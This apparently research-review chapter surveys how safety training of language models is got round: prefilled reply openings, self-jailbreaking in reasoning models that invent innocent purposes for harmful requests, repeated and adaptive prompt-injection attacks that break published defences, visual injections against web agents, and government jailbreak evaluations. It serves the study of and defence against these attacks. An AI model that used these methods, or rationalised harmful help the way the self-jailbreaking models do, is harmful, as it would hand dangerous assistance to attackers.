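Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training has its effect. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. For each of 330 harmful requests, they obtained a harmful answer from another model. They then went through the answer token by token, giving both versions the request and the answer so far and comparing the probabilities they assigned to the next token. At position k, the difference is

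D_k = KL(π(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<k))

where x is the request and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. In both models, D_k was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Suppose safety training lowers the probability that a reply to the forgery request opens with an offer of help from 0.5 to 0.001, but the model still gives the instructions 90% of the time after that opening. The probability of getting the instructions this way falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, which is an excellent result in an ordinary test. But an attacker who can write the opening gets them 90% of the time, as before training. ReGap would still be large and positive for such a reply.

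#### Why training stops at the opening

Even before safety training, base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its replies with a standard refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe just by making it likely to open with such a phrase.

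Reinforcement learning then does little to change the rest of the reply, because it scores only replies that the model itself writes. If only one reply in a thousand opens harmfully, even an accurate reward will rarely penalise what follows such an opening. Demonstrations written by people leave the same gap, since people don't naturally write replies that begin to help with a crime and then refuse.

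Later theoretical work also traces the cause to the training process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF, DPO and training on example replies all give early tokens stronger training signals, because all later predictions depend on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a fixed number of steps of DPO or training on example replies changes mainly the early tokens.

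#### Extending training deeper into the reply

Qi and colleagues next trained Llama 2 7B chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. Afterwards, D_k was much higher at later positions, and attacks succeeded less often.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
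|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the reply supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Attacks that supply the start of the reply closely resemble the new training examples, so the large improvement against them is unsurprising. Attacks that use optimised text are a more independent test, and their success rate fell by only half, which suggests that depth matters but does not account for every failure. Because the comparison is with the original model, some of the improvement may also come from additional safety training of any kind. In a general test of quality, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

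The training method affects how deep the effect goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe replies was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also held up better when an attacker supplied the opening of the reply. Ordinary DPO's 3.3 is still well above zero, so its effect is only relatively shallow.

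*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before replying. The effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision to help or refuse, and then faded. Overwriting that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. Much of the protection had moved from the first words of the answer to the decision before it, although training had also made the text after the decision more resistant.

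Even where training hardly changes the later words of a reply, the model may still have information about whether they are harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports experiments that inserted the marker for the start of the assistant's turn partway through a reply. The model's internal state at the marker differed between harmful and harmless replies, and the difference was clearer in longer replies. The state at the reply's last word was much less informative. A developer may therefore be able to use information the model already has without teaching it again what is harmful.

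#### The Kimi K3.1 Pro test

Some recent models still give harmful help when a user writes the start of their reply. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they began its reply with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, so people running their own copies can write the start of a reply, while a company that offers a closed model can withhold that option.

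FAR.AI had found nearly the same contrast in DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request, but that 99.6% of attacks succeeded when the testers controlled the start of the reply. But an attack that used only the user's prompt succeeded every time, so attackers did not need to control the reply.

A faulty reward alone does not easily explain the Kimi result. The model refused nearly all direct requests, which suggests that training had favoured refusing on those prompts, yet a few words at the start of the reply were enough to reverse the outcome. This reversal is expected if the training was shallow, but it does not follow from the faulty-reward account, which concerns how a reward ranks whole replies to a given prompt.

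Someone who blames a misspecified reward could treat the supplied harmful opening as part of the prompt and say that the reward is wrong there. But correcting the reward would achieve little unless training also included replies with harmful openings. Both explanations can be true of the same model. A faulty reward could make harmful openings likely on some prompts, while shallow training could leave little to stop the reply after any harmful opening. FAR.AI's test measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether safety training's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro are concentrated at the start of replies or too weak throughout.

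### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Further training can also make a model lose refusals it has learned. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat on an ordinary summarising task, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a penalty that mainly kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each reply close to the original model's, the rate rose only to 3.2%. This supports their claim that much of the protection against harmful answers depends on how a reply begins. The damage varies by model, since the same summarising task hardly affected Gemma.

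Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a much larger effect from training in mathematics, science and code. They studied open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen, Llama and Phi. On 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no adversarial attack, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while their reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time.

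The reasoning often first described a request as harmful and then added an innocent purpose the user had never mentioned, such as research or fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. One model had trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers found none of the common self-jailbreaking phrases in them.

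The models could still recognize the requests as harmful, answering "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe. In the main test, GPT-5 scored the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, so a single useful detail was enough. But among 102 self-jailbreaking cases that the researchers examined closely, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning they gave an accurate outline with some specific details.

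#### The effect of the reasoning itself

To test whether the invented excuses contribute to the harmful answers, Yong and Bach looked for patterns in one 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity that correspond to complying and to judging a request harmful. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 on average and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. They then had the model rewrite each such sentence until it contained no excuse, and the changes after the new sentences were close to zero. Artificially raising the harmfulness measure after an excuse brought back refusals.

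This is good evidence that the excuses matter, but they are only part of the cause. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the model's internal activity already leaned strongly towards compliance, whereas the original model's leaned towards refusal. In every model, at least 40% of the harmful answers followed reasoning with no detected excuse.

#### Restoring refusals with a little safety data

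Yong and Bach then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from the start, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 on science and mathematics. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. About 37% of the safe answers from the retrained 7-billion-parameter model still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, so the new training mostly stopped the excuses from leading to harmful answers.

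Jailbreaks remained more successful than plain requests. Against the repaired 7-billion-parameter model, supplying the start of the reply worked 14.6% of the time, down from 92.1%, and a large collection of varied jailbreaks worked 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. Training on many more safety examples of the same kind barely helped. The varied jailbreaks succeeded 24.6% of the time against the Llama model trained on 50 examples and 21.4% of the time against a model trained on the full set of 1,000. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data needs to include hostile prompts as well as plain harmful requests, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

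A faulty reward is a poor explanation for the original loss of refusals. Several of the models, including the repaired one, learned reasoning from worked examples without any reward. Others were trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. A reward for correct mathematics isn't applied to choices between a harmful reply and a refusal, though one could call it misspecified because it leaves out safety. The original models' low rates of harmful answers also suggest that their safety training had worked on these requests. If later training can undo safety training, the mix and order of training stages should affect safety even when every safety label is right. The 50-example repair fits that prediction.

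A model could still have both problems. A faulty reward could weaken its refusals on some prompts during safety training, and reasoning training could then weaken them more widely. ReGap would combine the two effects.

Yong and Bach's results apply most directly to small open models whose developers add reasoning without repeating safety training. They do not show that reasoning is harmful in general, and OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra suggest it can also help.

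## Controlled comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks

Safety training often leaves a model with a small chance of giving harmful help, and an attacker can keep trying for as long as the service allows. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests and wordings are much less likely to succeed than others, which makes repetition less effective than the formula predicts, but attackers also learn from their failures, which makes it more effective.

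### Repeated attempts without learning

Tests usually report an average success rate over many requests, but the average does not determine how many requests repeated attempts will break. Suppose single attempts at 100 harmful requests succeed 0.1% of the time on average. If every request has the same 0.1% chance, a thousand attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If ten requests have a 1% chance and the other 90 have none, a thousand attempts at each will break only those ten. When requests differ like this, a long run of failures on one request is evidence that it is one of the hard ones.

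*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found uneven success rates across 159 harmful requests in records of repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models. For any one request, the probability that all k attempts failed shrank exponentially with k, as expected for independent attempts. Averaged over all requests, it shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b, because a few requests had tiny success rates. With b = 0.5, an attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to reduce the share of requests on which every attempt fails tenfold.

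Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent b is constant. In Biroli's model of repeated attacks, b rises slowly with the number of attempts. The model fits results from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. If b does rise, a developer who extrapolates from a small test with a fixed exponent would underestimate a persistent attacker.

The wording of each attempt matters too. Biroli's model gives each variation of a request its own chance of success, which is the same for every reply to that variation. Suppose half of the variations never work and the other half work 0.2% of the time. An attacker who samples a thousand replies to one random variation has a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% for one reply to each of a thousand random variations. The model covers only attackers who vary the request at random, without using earlier replies.

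Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If an automatic judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a hundred harmless replies will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeated unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, as Xie and colleagues' check did, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

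### What attackers learn from failures

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from learning, separately from how much it gains from extra attempts. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule of its task, for example by revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw all its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defender started afresh each round.

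| Defender | Attack success in the first round | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

This table combines the effects of learning and repetition. The increase is also partly due to the design, because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. A smaller experiment on three scenarios isolates the effect of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no record of them succeeded in none. The sample is small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

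Most of what the attackers learned was specific to one defender. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten but in only 12% against the other two. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 usually worked on Gemini, but those that had beaten Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. A fixed attack set collected from older or weaker models may therefore make a new model look safer than it is.

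Defenders can also benefit from memory. In three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender started each round fresh and in 31% when it kept the earlier conversation. An attacker who can open a new session after each refusal takes away this advantage.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The defences used instructions added to the prompt, further training of the model, separate filters, or checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

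| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 4% | 99% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | – | 100% |
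| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Near 0% | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% |

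For RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the table gives only the adaptive result. The results for the four filters and MELON come from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching come from agents running on the MetaSecAlign model.

Spotlighting's 1% attack success rate largely reflects the choice of model, since the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence contributed very little even before attackers adapted to it.

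#### Access and budget

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results and used the most promising inputs to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successes by hand.

The search attack used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It received the agent's text output and, for filters, the filter's confidence score. A second attack trained a language model through reinforcement learning, in 32 sessions of five attempts each. This model received the section of the original paper that explained how the defence worked. Against some defences, the attack also used the target's output probabilities, which made it a grey-box attack in those cases. RPO was the only defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked with a method that needs the model's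 weights, and that attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Most successful searches needed only a small part of their query budget. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Knowing the defence also helped the attacker, raising the search's success rate against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B from 76% with no information about the defence to 95% with full details.

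#### Differences between models and defences

Adaptive attacks broke every defence, but some models and defences held up better than others. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 75% of the time. The search's success rate was 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that more parallel searches would also achieve high success rates against this model, but they did not test this.

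Defences can also slow an attack without stopping it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A service that bans users after a few suspicious inputs might still benefit from the extra queries, but the study did not include such a service.

#### People and automated search

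Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to inject instructions into agents. They could watch what the agents did but did not know which defence, if any, they faced. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

Results exist for both people and the search attack on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. This comparison is between one search per scenario and up to several hundred people, so it mostly shows the benefit of many independent attackers. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

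Individual submissions usually failed. Against MELON, 0.0% to 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, under a stricter rule that also required the agent to finish the user's task. A company that measured only the success rate per submission would have considered MELON a strong defence, although participants beat it in every scenario.

#### Stored attacks and attacks found during training

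The failures of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the most relevant to safety training, because all three had trained models on hostile inputs. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on attacks that are weak or prepared in advance. They contrast this with robust optimisation, in which the developer searches for new attacks throughout training. If L(θ, a) is the loss of a model with weights θ on attack a, the two goals are

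training on stored attacks: make the average of L(θ, a) over the stored attacks small

robust optimisation: make the largest L(θ, a) over all permitted attacks small

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 jailbreaks and trains a model to refuse them. The list stays the same while the model changes, so training never reveals which prompts work on the updated model. An attacker who starts searching after training will look for those prompts. In robust optimisation, the developer searches for jailbreaks again whenever the weights change and trains the model to refuse them.

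Nasr and colleagues base this claim on earlier research on image classifiers, where only the second method produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. They did not train a language model this way. The search is also harder for text, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Gradient-based attacks work best on images, but Nasr and colleagues consider current ones still unreliable against language models in general.

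Gaps in the training examples explain these failures better than a reward that ranks replies wrongly. The examples for all three defences treated resisting the attack as correct, but they did not include the attacks that later succeeded. The results do not rule out that training pushed in the right direction but too weakly, since Nasr and colleagues measured only how the finished systems behaved.

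#### Limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and explicitly did not try to measure how hard it was to break. The success rates can't be compared across defences because the benchmarks, models and attacks differed. Most of the defences came from academic papers or were small open filters, and the main commercial exception was Google's Model Armor. None of the tests covered a full commercial system with account bans and human review.

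Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising type of defence, "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. They skipped these because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, though they add that such systems can do only a limited range of tasks. The study is strong evidence against trusting fixed tests, but it does not show that every possible defence fails.

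### Smaller gaps in later comparisons

Other researchers have since found smaller differences between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. These results may still overstate the difference, because the paper tested fixed attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on only 40 of those, chosen for their vulnerability.

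An adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its adaptive attack got past most defences that had stopped the fixed attack, but sometimes did worse than the fixed attack against defences that were already weak. A cautious tester would run both and report the higher success rate.

Developers also cannot estimate how a defence will perform under adaptive attack by adding a standard margin to its fixed-attack result, because the margin varies by defence and by model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares defences on 300 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Fixed attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against Spotlighting and 8.0% against a simple reminder to behave safely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adaptive attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time against Spotlighting and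 16.3% against the reminder, so a developer relying on the fixed results could easily have chosen the defence that was about twice as easy to break. Against a defence that checks both inputs and outputs, the adaptive attack raised the success rate by 7.7 percentage points on Llama and 35.3 points on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Most of these comparisons used small or older models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models with black-box access on 7,826 harmful intents, ranging from copyright infringement to cyber attacks. Open models, with their refusals removed, wrote the attacks. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

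| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises prepared in advance | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One prompt refined after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search over many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The prepared disguises included encodings, split-up requests and standard role-play templates. Wei and colleagues had success with similar methods in 2023, but developers seem to have largely fixed this weakness since then. The two iterative attacks, refinement and tree search, accounted for 76% of successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5.

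These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a single tree search sends many prompts but counts as one attempt. Each intent received one tree search but six disguises. Even if each of the 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had involved a different intent, they would still have broken only 1.0% of intents, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

Long sequences of refinement contributed little. About half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, and few needed more than two steps. Much of the advantage may therefore come from writing several new prompts for each request, and learning from refusals may matter less than it did in Jain and colleagues' contests.

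Fable 5.1 is an exception to the general pattern. A single persuasive rewording, written without feedback from the model, worked against it almost as often as tree search. An attack therefore does not have to be iterative to succeed against a recent model, but it may have to be written for the particular request.

Fable 5's attack success rates were low partly because it often gave no answer. It replied to 56% of the attempts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that received a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Declining to answer does protect against harmful requests, but it may come with more over-refusal, which Franco did not measure.

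The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain than the others because a newer model wrote the attacks against it. The refinement attack covered only 27 of the 55 types of harm for Fable 5 and 38 for Opus 4.8. The judges reviewed only replies that an automatic scorer had flagged, so the study may have missed some successes. The judges also varied widely in strictness. If all five had to agree, the combined success rate for tree search and persuasion would fall from 5.8% to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, from 2.7% to 0.8% for Fable 5 and from 8.2% to 4.1% for Fable 5.1.

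### Images and web agents

Web agents read pages partly or entirely from screenshots, so an attacker can plant a prompt injection in an image. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether adaptive attacks have the same advantage when the injection is visual. The researchers created 360 web pages with pop-ups that looked harmless but led to a fake sign-in form, a permission request or a file download. The dangerous address was in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

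The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images. One type of agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights, and could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack succeeded if the agent typed something into the fake form, granted the permission or requested the file before the defence intervened.

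| Defence and type of agent | Fixed pop-ups | Adaptive pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense, screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard looks for signs of injection in the screenshot, In-Context Defense gives the agent examples of how to resist, and DeAction checks each action against the user's task. The pattern found with text clearly holds in the first four rows. In all the other combinations, the fixed pop-ups already succeeded at least 87% of the time, about as often as with no defence, so adaptation could add little. The average of about 92% for adaptive attacks therefore reflects the weakness of most of the defences more than the value of adapting.

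The choice of fixed attack set made a larger difference than adaptation did. The detector WARD-2B stopped every pop-up in an older set that contained explicit harmful instructions. It stopped almost none of the new fixed pop-ups, which succeeded 87.0% of the time against the agent that saw page elements and 91.5% of the time against the other agent. Zhang and colleagues had designed the new pop-ups to hide what such detectors look for, so people had in effect adapted the attacks before the test began.

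Successful pages also transferred well to other models, unlike the attacks in Jain and colleagues' contests. With the same defences in place, they worked in 84% to 95% of runs with two other image-reading models, depending on the model and the type of agent. One likely reason is that an ordinary-looking pop-up does not rely on a weakness specific to one model.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and the success rate of the fixed pop-ups fell to zero. But the detector's false-alarm rate on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both agents to 39% for the screenshot-only agent and 77% for the other. The success rates before and after retraining are both for the fixed pop-ups, so the experiment shows only that training on stored attacks stopped those attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not report a new adaptive search against the retrained detector.

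## Tests of released systems by government and independent evaluators

Most controlled comparisons test attacks on a model, a single filter or a small agent. Companies release larger systems, in which classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs and staff may ban suspicious accounts. Government and independent evaluators attack these systems much as an outsider would, although some also work with developers before release.

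### Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. A yes-or-no test would not distinguish the systems that took minutes to break from those that took hours. UK AISI therefore reports how long its experts needed, while FAR.AI estimates a cost in dollars.

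Evaluators concentrate on universal jailbreaks because someone planning a serious attack needs help with many steps, not just one harmful answer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The requests can all fall within one category, such as biological misuse. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of harmful requests in one subject area. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank CNAS, applies the term to text that works on many different requests, even in unrelated subjects. Because these definitions differ, two evaluators can agree on how a system behaves but disagree about whether it has a universal jailbreak.

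In its best-known comparison, UK AISI had experts try to get help with biological misuse from two unnamed leading models released six months apart. They succeeded with the first in 10 minutes, because an expert found a publicly known attack that still worked. The second required a new attack and over seven hours, about 40 times as much expert time.

The fortyfold difference is progress against attackers who rely on published methods. It is weaker evidence of progress against attackers who invent their own, because nobody measured how long a new attack on the first model would have taken. If that would also have taken several hours, blocking the known attack could account for most of the difference.

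Expert hours also measure only the time needed to discover an attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who obtains a finished one can skip that work. The hours also don't measure how much harm the model's answers could do. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance doesn't establish that its information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

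### Differences between harms, companies and forms of access

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies almost as much within a single model as it did between those two. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes, and others' took about five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

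A thirtyfold difference within one model suggests that its protection does not come mainly from a general understanding of harmful intent. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, and some of their added classifiers cover only that subject. UK AISI also notes that requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block without obstructing ordinary users. Protection can be uneven even within a subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

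Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. People who have the weights can remove a model's refusals with further training and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer also cannot repair copies already downloaded.

More capable models resist attacks only slightly better. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rates of attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). Davies considered the effect of capability small compared with the fortyfold gain that followed targeted investment in classifiers and training.

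The two results are not directly comparable, because the competition tested AI agents on many kinds of request, while the fortyfold figure comes from expert attacks on biological safeguards. A low R² also doesn't show what explains resistance. The main evidence that investment matters is that large improvements came after companies added new safeguards. UK AISI points out that capability can even help an attacker, when the main model can read an encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot. This has the same structure as Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation, but the mismatch is between two models instead of two stages of training.

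### UK AISI's tests in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. In separate tests by outside experts, the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. That result covers only known attacks and does not show how long it would take to find a new one.

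The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model could still carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked these attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. Some of that search may have followed UK AISI's tests, so the two results do not show that human experts find jailbreaks better than automated search does.

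Testing produced a similar result for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew for part of June 2026 under a US government order. According to CNAS, Anthropic's system card reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. The extra days matter because a cyber attacker is likely to want an agent that completes a whole operation, and a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail later in the task.

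GPT-5.5 took slightly less expert time to jailbreak than the better-protected model in the 2025 comparison, but this doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving. The GPT-5.5 test concerned cyber misuse, where legitimate and harmful work overlap more than in biology. UK AISI's methods have also improved. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An hour of expert work is a harder test with better tools, so expert hours are a poor way to compare systems tested at different times.

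#### Newer models

UK AISI's list of its red-team research, which runs to 23 November 2026, includes no jailbreak test of GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra covers cyber attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, not jailbreaks. UK AISI may have tested both models' safeguards privately. It wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies.

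The public evidence on GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks comes mostly from its developer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate on attacks the developer chose cannot be converted into the number of hours an outside expert would need to jailbreak the model.

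### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI applied the same set of attacks to several companies' systems, so its results are easier to compare across companies than UK AISI's. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 add to an attack, disguise its content or follow up on the model's first reply. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, far too many to test.

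Timm and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced attacker choose another 500. They tried these on 360 harmful goals, split evenly among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the goals were requests for specific technical information, and the rest were less technical requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

Each combination went through three stages, separately for each system and subject:

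| Stage | Harmful goals in the subject | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 8 | 50% |
| Second screen | 24 | 50% |
| Full test | 72 | 75% |

The screens save money without discarding many effective attacks. A combination that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing the first screen. Combinations that passed the full test counted as universal jailbreaks.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
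|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
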